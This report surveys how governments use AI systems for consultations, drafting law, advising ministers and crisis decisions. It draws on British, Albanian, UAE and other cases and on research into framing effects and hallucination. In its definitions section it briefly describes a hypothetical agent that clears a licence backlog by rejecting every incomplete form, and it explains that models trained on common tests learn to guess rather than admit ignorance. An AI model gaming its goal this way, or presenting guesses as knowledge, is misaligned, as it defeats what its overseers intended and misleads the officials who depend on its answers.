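# Governments' reliance on AI systems for policy, crisis decisions and agreements between states

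## How governments decide and where AI systems enter

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort evidence, draft policy and law, and prepare decisions for ministers and military commanders. Some writers propose that these systems also monitor or enforce agreements between states. How much this reliance matters depends largely on the stage of a decision at which officials use the system, and on whether they could still do the work without it.

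### An ordinary decision

Political scientists often describe policymaking as a cycle. In *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Medaglia (2025) uses the standard four stages: agenda-setting, where only some problems get official attention; formulation, where a problem leads to a programme or a bill; implementation; and evaluation. The cycle is a useful simplification, though in practice the stages overlap, repeat or run in parallel.

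Suppose a housing ministry is considering a licence for holiday lets. The issue reaches the agenda because residents complain, newspapers report the complaints and a few members of parliament ask questions. An AI system can process far more of this material than a press office, and *AI is changing the policy cycle. Are policymakers ready?*, published by the United Nations information centre UNRIC, describes gauging public sentiment from large volumes of text as a typical first use. But such a system relies on what people post online, and Medaglia warns that it may give too much weight to digitally confident groups.

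Officials then gather evidence, such as how many lets there are and what happened to rents in cities that already license them. A language model can summarise the research, and other AI systems can forecast effects. Officials use the evidence to draw up options, which might range from doing nothing to a register, a licence or a cap on numbers. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* describes systems that suggest alternatives and estimate which groups a policy would affect. AI can also help officials judge whether a proposal is politically feasible. Apolitical's *Sense making and making sense* mentions a British tool that analyses years of parliamentary debate for signs of how politicians might react to a proposal.

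Next the ministry publishes its proposal and invites replies. The OECD's list of uses at this stage includes finding recurring topics, clustering opinions, detecting outliers and ranking policy options by preference. Ranking goes well beyond clerical work, because whoever configures the system has to decide, for example, whether the same template letter from ten thousand landlords counts as one opinion or ten thousand.

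Drafting turns the chosen option into legal text. AI systems can produce a first draft from templates and existing legislation, compare it with current law, and flag ambiguous terms or conflicts, such as a definition of "let" that clashes with the tax code.

In Britain, civil servants usually put a decision to the minister in a "submission", a document that explains why the decision is due, sets out several options with their risks and benefits, and recommends one. According to *Making decisions in government*, a guide from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, officials supply expertise and ministers exercise judgement. If the matter affects other departments, the minister must also get agreement in cabinet, in a committee of ministers or by letter.

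Officials who advise ministers have always partly shaped their decisions. In the Institute for Government's *Handling submissions as a special adviser*, the former environment secretary George Eustice warns against submissions that offer three options, two that make no sense and one that officials want. David Davis, another former minister, complained about summaries of summaries, which he saw as a way of controlling information. An AI system that drafts the list of options or condenses the evidence enters at this stage, and the minister then chooses from options it helped to write.

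Once the scheme has been running, evaluators ask whether it worked. AI systems can search monitoring reports and complaints for patterns faster than people can, but governments seem to use them less for evaluation than for earlier stages of the policy cycle. The OECD examined 200 government uses of AI and found relatively few in policy evaluation. *Artificial Intelligence in Policymaking*, a study of policy documents from eight European countries, identified 33 planned or current actions involving AI, and more of them concerned agenda-setting than evaluation.

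### A military crisis

In a military crisis, the same work has to happen in hours. Suppose a navy loses contact with a patrol boat near a disputed island, and the boat's last message mentions a foreign vessel approaching fast. A duty officer sets the agenda by deciding whether to wake the defence minister. The evidence is a few radar tracks, some intercepted radio traffic and a satellite picture that may be three hours old. Staff officers sketch options (wait, send a second boat, send aircraft, telephone the other capital), and consultation is limited to a lawyer, the foreign ministry and perhaps an ally. Drafting means writing orders and a message to the other government. The head of government decides, and evaluation means watching what the other side does, usually when the next decision is already due.

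An AI system could help at each of these points. It could flag the lost contact, combine the radar and satellite reports, translate the intercepts, list options and forecast how the other government would respond to them, and draft the message. The shortage of time makes this help attractive, but it also removes most of the chances to catch a mistake.

Those occasions are plentiful in peacetime. A civil servant complains in Civil Service World's *Submissions of authority* that submissions can circulate in a department for months while colleagues argue in the comments. During that time, a colleague might also notice a wrong figure. The Institute for Government's *Understanding policy making* (2024) advises ministers to question junior officials as well as senior ones, bring in outside specialists and ask about the assumptions beneath the analysis. Ministers can do little of that in one night.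 A faulty summary about the patrol boat may have only one reader before it does harm, compared with perhaps a dozen for one about holiday lets.

Decisions in a crisis can be harder to reverse than other decisions that governments make quickly. Tracey Crouch, a former junior minister, recalled decisions that began with a conversation in the morning and ended with an answer by evening. A government can usually amend a grant scheme the following month, but it cannot undo a missile strike.

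### Language models and AI agents

The OECD defines an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This includes the fraud-scoring tools that tax offices have run for years. A language model is one kind of AI system, which developers train on large amounts of text and which produces text in answer to an instruction. Training adjusts the model's many internal numbers until it predicts well how a passage continues. Developers then train it further to give useful answers. When an official types a request, the model generates its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on the request and the words already generated.

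An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software tools. A language model asked to summarise the replies on holiday lets returns a page of text. An agent given the same task might open the database, sort the replies, write the summary, send it to three departments and book a meeting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by this ability to act directly on connected systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm.

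A model can answer two requests with the same facts differently because its reply depends on every word of the request. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested this with a classic problem in which a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other offers a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. A second version describes the first programme's outcome as 400 certain deaths. Across four scenarios of this type, describing the outcomes as losses lowered the share of answers that picked the certain option by 27 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model. The gap narrowed in all six models once they could read two short cards of further information, although the researchers caution that a change in the format of the request may explain part of the narrowing.

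These were mostly older models, and the researchers had them answer without working through intermediate steps first. Chandramouli and Gernand cite another 2026 study, by Ge and colleagues, in which models that reason before answering were not swayed. That is only partly reassuring, because giving advice is a different task from choosing between two gambles. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether a person should take a consequential step, such as a treatment or an investment, and gave the odds either as a chance of success or as the matching chance of failure. The recommendation changed between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32.4% of cases. For GPT-5, a reasoning model, the figure was 33.4%. Reversals from "yes" to "no" were rare, at 0.63%, and the most common change was from "uncertain" under the success wording to "no" under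 the failure wording. The difference between those two answers matters to a minister. The effect also seems reducible. In a smaller test, putting the probabilities into a standard form first cut the rate of change from 34.2% to 6.7%.

A fluent answer can also be false. Readers tend to take a well-written paragraph as a sign that its author knows the subject, but this inference fails with a language model, because the same process produces both true and false sentences and makes them equally fluent. Researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

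Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with the initial training on text. Writing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. From this they derive that, apart from some small correction terms, a model's rate of false output is at least twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would confuse valid with invalid statements. Both rates can be low where facts follow a pattern, as spelling does. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

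Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests end up with models that guess.

Hallucinations have become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for that report. Progress has been uneven. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five fairly recent models, none of them the strongest on the market by late 2026, invent the names of software packages. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of all package mentions were invented, and the best of the five did about as well as the best model of 2024.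 The wording of a question also affects how often models invent answers. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six openly available models on terms that do not exist. They made something up 33.4% of the time when asked what a term meant and 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, with very large differences between models. An official who asks what an imaginary Coastal Lettings Act requires is therefore more likely to get an invented answer than one who first asks whether the act exists.

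### Occasional use, use by default and reliance

An official who shortens a speech with a language model once a month uses the model occasionally. A consultation unit uses one by default if it runs every batch of replies through the model first, while staff still read a good sample and could read the rest before the deadline if they had to. The unit relies on the model once the ministry has disbanded the team of readers and set deadlines that only the model can meet.

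The test for reliance is whether the office could still do the task well, in the time it has, if the AI system were wrong or withdrawn. A withdrawal is obvious, since the supplier ends the contract or the system stops working, and the office then needs another way to do the work. A wrong answer looks just like a right one, so the office needs someone who knows enough to notice the error. The time limit also matters, because naval staff who could plot radar tracks by hand in a day still rely on the system if their commander needs an answer in ten minutes.

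A ministry may rely entirely on a flood model that it runs twice a year, so frequency of use does not by itself show how much an office relies on a system. Reliance can be reasonable, as it is with payroll software and weather forecasts. But a government can also come to rely on a system without anyone choosing to, and Medaglia describes two ways this happens. Staff who no longer practise a task lose the skill, and the office loses the knowledge of how to do it. An administration that builds its work around one supplier's product also finds it harder to change course later.

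### Five terms

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, or to overlook what the machine missed. Medaglia gives the example of the algorithm that replaced cancelled school exams in Britain. Officials repeatedly trusted its "objectivity" before it emerged that the algorithm had disproportionately marked down disadvantaged pupils.

*Human sign-off* means that a person must approve what an AI system proposes before it takes effect. This gives someone the power to refuse, but that person may not have the time and knowledge to use it well.

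*Escalation* is a step that raises the intensity or scope of a conflict, such as sending armed aircraft after the patrol boat or extending the dispute to a second island. Governments sometimes escalate on purpose and sometimes by accident, for example when one side mistakes the other's precaution for an attack.

*Misalignment* is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it intend. For example, an agent told to clear a backlog of licence applications might do so by rejecting every form with a page missing. It would have worked efficiently and made no factual error, but it would not have done what those people intended.

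The *commitment problem* is the difficulty two states have in making a deal both want when neither can be sure the other will keep it. For example, two governments might both prefer to withdraw their navies from a disputed island, but each fears that the other's boats would return as soon as its own had left. No higher authority can reliably punish a state that breaks the deal.

People who agree on all of this still disagree about what governments should do. Some hold that governments should use AI more, because slow and badly informed decisions also do harm. Others object that relying on AI shifts power from officials and voters to the systems and the firms that supply them. Some expect AI advice to make military crises more dangerous, while others expect it to calm them. The boldest proposal addresses the commitment problem, which is that governments cannot credibly promise one another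 to keep the peace. Its supporters argue that AI systems could keep the peace by enforcing agreements between states.

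## What governments already hand to AI systems

By late 2026, governments used AI systems mostly for reading and writing tasks, such as sorting letters from the public, summarising reports and checking draft laws. Albania gave an AI system the most senior formal role, a seat in its cabinet, but a year later there was no public evidence that the system had decided anything. Governments often announce uses of AI before putting them into practice, so it matters whether a system has only been announced, is on trial, or is used routinely by staff.

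### Sorting replies from the public

Consult belongs to Humphrey, a set of AI tools that British government engineers built for civil servants. In 2025 the Independent Water Commission, which was reviewing the water sector for the government, had more than 50,000 responses to sort. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted them into themes in about two hours at a cost of £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Horton (2025) reports in *Government-built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* that sorting by hand would have taken weeks. The review informed the government's decision to abolish Ofwat, the regulator of water companies in England and Wales.

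If the 22 hours are total working time, that is about a second and a half per response, far too little to reread them all. The team reviewed the responses from "stakeholders" in detail by hand, so a person was probably less likely to read a household's letter than a water company's.

To evaluate Consult, the government compared its work with that of two groups of experts. Consult agreed with at least one group almost 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time, and the government concluded that the tool was at least as accurate as people. But these percentages are not comparable, because Consult had two chances to find a match and each human group had only one. A fairer measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when one reviewer finds most of the themes that another chose and adds few extra ones. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against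 the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other, so it still did better, but by much less. Because the experts disagreed so often, agreement with them does not show that Consult chose the right themes.

Consult is past the trial stage. Officials have also used it on 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetics and 800 responses about digital inclusion. Its use across the whole of government is still only planned. Ministers advertise a saving of 75,000 days of staff time a year, worth £20 million, but this is a projection.

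Demand for such tools may grow because the public has AI as well. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, who points out that people in Britain can already use an AI tool to object to planning applications. If thousands of objections arrive, a planning office may be unable to read them before the deadline without AI, and would then depend on a tool that had been only a convenience.

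### Advising officials

Redbox, another Humphrey tool, let civil servants summarise long documents and draft briefing notes. Before Redbox, staff at the Department for Business and Trade could use public chatbots but could not give them classified information, according to the department's record *DBT: Redbox*. The UK government counts 5,330 users at the tool's peak, but *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) reports more than 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025. Marsh heads technology research at AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns for transparency about such systems.

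In October 2025 the government said it would stop developing Redbox, and it closed the tool that December. Officials kept using AI to write their briefings. Microsoft and other firms had started to supply similar tools, often within software deals the government already had. The Cabinet Office is moving to Google's Gemini, Marsh reports, and the Ministry of Justice has a deal with OpenAI to give 2,500 civil servants ChatGPT Enterprise. After Redbox closed, officials had more AI tools, and more of them came from American firms, which worries some critics.

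The Department for Business and Trade kept its own version of Redbox, which it had spent two years adapting for its staff, as Dennen explains in *From Redbox to DBT Assist*. The tool can analyse documents, draft text and search government sources. It also checks submissions to ministers for weak arguments and thin evidence. In the department's *From Redbox to Assist* (2026), a policy adviser praises this checker as "an independent pair of eyes", though it is less independent if the official drafted the submission with the same tool.

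Answers to parliament confirm that British officials now use AI tools routinely. In April 2026 departments had to say whether they had used AI to help draft policy or legislation in the past year. *Department for Business and Trade* (Dearden, 2026) lists first drafts, summaries and research. *Ministry of Justice* (Richards, 2026) lists brainstorming, clarifying drafts and searching for public information. Brainstorming may matter most, because it can affect which options officials consider.

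Other governments have built their own chatbots for research and summaries. Switzerland has GovGPT, which runs on an open model from Meta. Among German states, Baden-Württemberg has F13 and Hamburg has LLMoin. Marsh notes that GovGPT has appeared repeatedly in the Swiss media but not on official government websites.

*The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), an investigation based on dozens of interviews with mostly unnamed insiders, reports that officials also used AI to analyse departments' bids in the British Treasury's June 2025 Spending Review, which divided up public money. Dunn concludes that software now helps decide how much Britain spends on housing, schools and hospitals. This conclusion goes further than the reported fact, because "analysing" a bid could mean anything from checking its sums to ranking it against the others.

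A representative of an AI company told Dunn that the British government uses his firm's products to analyse new education and defence policies. This does not show whether AI systems also advise commanders during military operations.

### What ministers say about their own use

Marsh found only one minister across Britain, Germany and Switzerland whose requests to a chatbot had become public. After a freedom of information request by *New Scientist*, the British government released seven questions that Peter Kyle had put to ChatGPT as technology secretary. He asked which podcasts he should appear on, what "digital inclusion" means, and why small and medium-sized British businesses are slow to adopt AI. The question about AI adoption concerns policy, and the answer could affect what a minister does next. When others asked for broader lists of prompts, the government refused the requests as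 "vexatious".

Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, have not used chatbots for ministerial business since they took office in September 2025, according to a freedom of information reply reported by Tech.eu (2026). Both use them outside work. Narayan's use includes background information and what he calls "core research", which are hard to separate from a minister's work. A government spokesperson added that AI tools support the work that the two ministers direct, so they may still read text drafted by a chatbot.

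Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told *Die Zeit* that he often spends one to two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He said he gives the model his unsorted ideas, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, thinks about the reply and starts again, usually for four or five rounds. But when AlgorithmWatch asked his ministry for the prompts he had written in his official capacity, the ministry replied that he had so far used no AI chatbots as minister.

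Both statements can be true only if a digital minister's thinking is not part of his job. Marsh rightly finds that hard to accept, since the advice that matters most to a minister often comes before there is any document to file. The German research ministry gave a similar reply about its minister, Dorothee Bär. The chancellery had missed its deadline to answer by April 2026.

Some leaders volunteer more about their use of AI. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool on his government's "active pension" bill and found its suggestions astonishing, "even down to specific wording". He gave no details of the tool. Estonian Prime Minister Kristen Michal told Stokel-Walker that he uses AI regularly. These remarks show that heads of government use AI systems, but not what difference the answers made.

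### Writing and checking the law

British officials who work on bringing AI into government told Dunn that an act of parliament already contains text written by a language model. When they read in April 2025 that the United Arab Emirates planned to be the first country to write laws with AI, they were tempted to reply that Britain had already done it, but decided to keep quiet. The officials were in a position to know, but they named neither themselves nor the act, so outsiders can't check the claim. The text could be anything from half a sentence to a whole clause.

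The official account is more modest but does not contradict theirs. In May 2026 the minister for the Cabinet Office was asked whether his department had used AI in drafting. He replied that officials most commonly use it "to check, critique, and otherwise interrogate drafts", and that a lead human drafter remains responsible for the text (Thomas-Symonds, 2026, *Cabinet Office*). "Most commonly" does not rule out other uses. The Welsh secretary had given much the same answer three weeks earlier, partly word for word (Stevens, 2026, *Wales Office*), which suggests that departments were working from an agreed text. Asked about the technology department, Narayan answered a slightly different question, saying that ministers had not used AI to draft law or policy and that officials use approved tools "across the breadth of their work" (Narayan, 2026, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*).

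The UAE has the most ambitious plan. It announced in April 2025 that AI would help write new laws and revise old ones. According to Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws*, a new Regulatory Intelligence Office oversees the project. The planned system would combine legislation with court judgments and data on government services, track how laws affect society, and suggest changes. Officials projected that this could speed up law-making by as much as 70%, but the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* describes the system as still under development. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the government's white paper is more cautious, putting coherence and clarity ahead of speed and providing for human oversight.

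Stokel-Walker describes tools and plans in five other countries. Several belong to parliaments and not to governments.

| Body | What the AI system does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Italian Senate | Groups similar amendments, finds overlaps, flags possible filibusters | In use |
| Italian Chamber of Deputies | Summarises committee amendments, checks bills against drafting standards | Project with the chamber's backing |
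| Brazilian Chamber of Deputies | Analyses and classifies legislative material; a chatbot for staff | In use; chatbot being introduced |
| New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office | Writes first drafts of notes that explain each clause of a bill | Tested in 2025 |
| Estonian parliament | Would check bills for errors | Suggested by the prime minister |
| US Department of Transportation | Would draft supporting text for new rules | Planned |

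Most of these systems sort, check or explain what people have written, and none, as described, writes the binding words of a law. The Estonian idea came from a human mistake in a draft law, which let online casinos avoid tax and cost the state about €2 million a month. A member of the public put together an AI checker that flagged problems in the text.

The American plan comes closer to making rules. Daniel Cohen, a lawyer at the Department of Transportation, said that the federal government would use Gemini to speed up deregulation, according to reporting by the news organisation ProPublica that Stokel-Walker cites. The "supporting text" matters because American agencies have to justify their rules, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency has not followed the required procedure. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, was shocked at how casually officials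 acknowledged using AI, and he warned that it could expose their rules to legal challenge. *AI-Generated Law*, published on Schneier on Security, describes a related proposal before Congress, in which Senator Jon Husted wants to use AI to cut back federal law.

Ukraine is testing a system that examines government decisions. For each one, it produces a table estimating whether the effect on citizens and businesses is positive, neutral or negative, and identifying who gains, such as the state, an industrial group or a single company. The digital ministry hopes this will expose hidden interests. In future, the prime minister and the speaker of parliament would receive such a brief before approving any bill or cabinet decision, according to 24 Kanal's *Майбутнє без помилок* ("A future without errors"). The article warns that the results are not yet fully reliable, and the ministry insists that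 a person will always make the final decision.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system with the face and voice of an actor in traditional dress, as a member of his new cabinet. It was to oversee all public procurement contracts and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", as the Tirana Times reported in *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). The promise was also relevant to Albania's bid to join the European Union, because the European Commission's reports on the country repeatedly criticise corruption in public tenders.

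Diella had already been running since January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website through which citizens use public services. The national information agency, AKSHI, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The chatbot is in routine use. According to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, the government claims more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents.

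There is little sign that Diella does the second job. In February 2026 it was technically still a chatbot, and an IT expert told Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, that there was no public evidence that it made decisions autonomously. That September, the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). The same article quotes an Albanian digital expert who considers Diella an ordinary online service with a human face and a name.

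A more favourable account comes from Alfapress, whose summary of a January 2026 *New York Times* article cites an analysis that credits Diella with more impartial procurement decisions. This seems doubtful, because it would mean the system improved tenders eight months before anyone had finished specifying what it should do.

The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said in September 2026 that she aimed to bring AI into public procurement by autumn 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. Rama has also announced a second system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement processes, and promised that losing bidders would be able to check every page by hand, as Albeu reports in *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*. When he presented the new procurement model, he said that technology would support every step but people would still make the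 decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. That arrangement is sensible, but it gives AI a much smaller role than that of an incorruptible minister.

The government has also never named anyone who would be legally responsible for Diella's decisions if it made any, and the opposition Democratic Party has taken the question to the Constitutional Court. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the agency behind Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. Diella's development is not among those tenders, according to IntelliNews in *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). But the people who run an AI system can change its instructions and data, so it can hardly be more trustworthy than they are.

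Albania has announced 83 more AI assistants, each assigned to one member of parliament. They would record sessions, brief members on what they missed and suggest responses during debates. The government expected them to be working by the end of 2026, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*.

### What officials ask

The names of these tools and their user numbers are often public, but the requests officials type into them almost never are. This gap is serious because a model's answer depends on the wording of the request. Marsh ran small tests with requests like those an official might write, changing details such as which politician would read the answer. In some cases, this alone reversed the model's assessment of the evidence, even though the request asked for an evidence-based answer. But Marsh had to guess what officials write, so the tests cannot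 show how often this happens in a real ministry.

Staff in the House of Commons office that helps members draft their own bills and amendments have access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat, but Smith (2026), in *Legislative Drafting*, told parliament that no record exists of whether or when they use it. Members of parliament who write to a department cannot easily tell whether a person or an AI system drafted the reply. Irish departments forbid staff to generate such replies with AI, according to Hosford (2026) in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*. In April 2025 the British government had no specific policy on using AI for these replies, though its staff had AI tools to help them draft, according to The New European's *Are government ministers turning to AI?*.

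Researchers can sometimes find traces of AI use in the finished text. *Calls for greater transparency*, a news release about work at Edinburgh Napier University, describes a study of parliamentary motions in Britain and Sweden. The researchers took about 1,400 motions from each country, all written between 2014 and 2020, before generative AI tools were available. They had a chatbot summarise each motion and write a new version from the summary, then trained software to tell the originals from the chatbot's versions. When they applied the software to recent motions, they found undeclared AI use. Because this method detects a style of writing, it would probably miss a politician who took an idea from a chatbot and wrote it up in their own words, as Wildberger's account of his working day suggests some do.

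The same difficulty arises with the tariffs that the United States announced in April 2025. Observers worked out the formula behind them and found that several chatbots, when asked how to fix trade deficits, gave the same formula and warned that it was very crude. Marsh suspects that officials took it from a chatbot but calls the case "admittedly unprovable". Officials could have arrived at a crude formula on their own, and only a record of what they asked chatbots could show where it came from.

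## The case for relying on AI more in government

Supporters of wider AI use usually begin with how governments make decisions without it. Laura Gilbert, who used to direct the Incubator for AI at 10 Downing Street, says in *How AI can transform policymaking* (2026) that she more than once watched "four blokes from the same school" make policy overnight in a Downing Street room, over pizza and beer, to be announced in the morning. She does not want AI everywhere, and in an interview with Rutkowska, *How to cut through the AI hype and build real solutions*, she advised starting with a problem rather than the technology.

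Gilbert's main example of a bad decision is Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion reform of 2014. It split the probation service, which supervises offenders outside prison, and handed low- and medium-risk cases to 21 private companies. The government would pay them based on reoffending figures, which take two years to arrive and which nobody can trace to a single company. The ministry ran no pilot. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but those who did reoffend committed 22% more offences each, and ending the contracts early cost taxpayers a further £467 million. She thinks such failures nearly always happen because nobody asked the questions that would have exposed the flaw.

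Supporters of relying on AI more in government make four claims. They say officials could read more of the evidence before a deadline, test options before choosing one, treat similar cases the same way and record how they did so, and avoid the harm of adopting AI too late.

### More evidence in the time available

The OECD counts synthesising research among the most notable benefits of AI for government offices. In April 2022, for example, the Ministry of Justice told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents". Gilbert complains that the people who decided this had presumably read none of the 60 years of research on such labels. Researchers have found that negative labels make other people expect reoffending, and that prisoners who feel stigmatised are more likely to reoffend after release, though Gilbert knows of no clean study showing that the word "resident" itself reduces reoffending.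 A language model could probably have given the decision-makers a usable summary of this research the same afternoon.

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports the largest British measurement of time saved. It covers a trial of Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, with 20,000 licences in twelve public bodies between October and December 2024. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 days over a working year, and 82% did not want to go back to working without it.

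The 26-minute figure is based on users' own estimates. In a survey near the end of the trial, they picked a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts took the middle of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes. No comparison group did the same work without Copilot. Only 7,115 people answered, and they were probably keener on the tool than most licence holders, since just 2% of them had never used it, whereas about a fifth of all licence holders didn't use it in a typical month. The government's statement to parliament, *AI in Government* (2025), overstates the methodology's strength by calling it "robust".

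The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve bodies, studied the use of its own 1,000 licences more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). About 70% of the licences went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. Participants kept a diary for a week, noting how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The analysts counted the time as a loss if participants had thrown the output away or had done the task only because they had Copilot. About a third returned their diaries. Most tasks showed small time savings, with the largest in writing, but scheduling meetings and generating images took longer than before.

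The department also watched six people do tasks with Copilot and five without. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that the Copilot users made slides over seven minutes faster on average, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. Their data analysis in Excel was slower and less accurate, although the diaries had suggested a possible saving there. Eleven people are too few to prove much, but the mismatch is a reason to distrust any figure based on users' own estimates of the time they saved, including the 26 minutes.

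The department found no evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement in those who had it. This is weak evidence that Copilot failed to raise productivity, because the department interviewed only six of those colleagues and productivity was not the evaluation's main focus.

The findings for policy staff are more discouraging. In the cross-government trial, policy teams had trouble with nuance and with sources that contained contrasting opinions, and weighing such opinions is a large part of a policy adviser's job. Thomas and Woolgar (2025), in *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*, say that policy and legal staff may find Copilot less useful than human resources staff do. But both trials used software from late 2024, and newer models may well do better.

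Users were happier with Policy Atlas, a tool built for policy work by the British innovation charity Nesta, which finds and summarises evidence on policies from around the world. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Kanders, 2026) describes pilots with 40 users at the health department and 10 at the Cabinet Office. A research officer at the health department said the tool had saved a great deal of time on an urgent request about what other countries do, but that understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as ever. Kanders, who helps develop the tool, accepts that it speeds up the search and leaves the judgement to people. Officials working to a deadline then have more time for judgement, unless ministers start setting shorter deadlines.

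The British trials make it plausible that AI saves minutes of work, at least on written tasks, but they did not measure whether ministers received better advice or made better decisions.

### Testing options before a decision

Governments often discover a policy's flaws by trying it on the public. AI might find some of them earlier and more cheaply. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a method in which a language model plays several "virtual stakeholders", each with its own concerns, who criticise a draft policy and propose changes. The model keeps the changes that better meet the requirements overall, writes a new draft and repeats the process. This method produced a strategy for reducing violent crime that was more detailed and closer to the evidence than one the model wrote in response to a simple request.

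The researchers call this a very small pilot and say its drafts are suited only to starting a discussion. A ministry planning to license holiday lets would also face the problem that a simulated landlord can raise only the objections the model predicts landlords would make.

The evidence on forecasting is much better, because forecasts can be checked against events. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), a platform that runs public forecasting contests, said that AI models were not yet better than its professional forecasters but might overtake them by mid-2027. In July an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems were now as accurate as "superforecasters", the most accurate human forecasters, on a changing set of questions. On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second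 and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports both results. It also cites a 2015 study which found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days away.

The best of these systems combine ordinary language models with a program that guides the research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It read 16 websites within two minutes, and after five it answered 7%, citing, among other reasons, that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that 50 years of vaccine research had failed. An official could check those reasons, which makes such an answer more useful than a number alone.

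Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares AI systems' wins in forecasting tournaments to exhibition results and says they do not prove that the systems are as good as human forecasters. Its author works with Preseen, which makes one of these systems, so the caution carries some weight.

A bigger difficulty for governments is that tournaments mostly test predictions of what will happen, whereas a minister wants to know what will happen if the government does one thing rather than another. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, and the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them. Experts at the institute thought current systems were still behind the top superforecasters on these questions, but would not guess whether the systems were better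 than an average smart person. They were preparing a new test.

Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose cities tend to license holiday lets when rents are already climbing. A forecaster could then correctly predict high rents in the cities that introduce licences, even if the licences were holding rents down. The minister needs to know how licences affect rents, and a forecaster who predicts rents well may not be able to estimate that effect.

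Mantic, another forecasting company, has already worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

### Consistency and a record

Two officials can read the same file and reach different conclusions, and the same official may decide differently at different times of day. The OECD calls this unwanted variation "noise" and argues that algorithms can reduce it because they are not affected by mood. Disagreements between the human experts in the Consult evaluation showed that the problem is real.

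The consistency argument is strongest for systems that apply a fixed rule to standard data, such as those that score tax returns. It is weaker for language models, whose advice can change with the wording of a request. A consistent system can also be inaccurate, because it will apply any flaw it has to every case. The OECD itself warns that flawed training data can amplify errors.

Someone also has to choose the method that the office will apply consistently. In *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, Turobov and Coyle (2026) used four AI methods to read 63 United Nations texts. The methods included pasting texts into a chat window, sending a whole archive through a commercial model, and mapping the archive with a statistical model. They found no technical criterion for choosing between the methods, so two ministries could each be consistent and still give their ministers different evidence.

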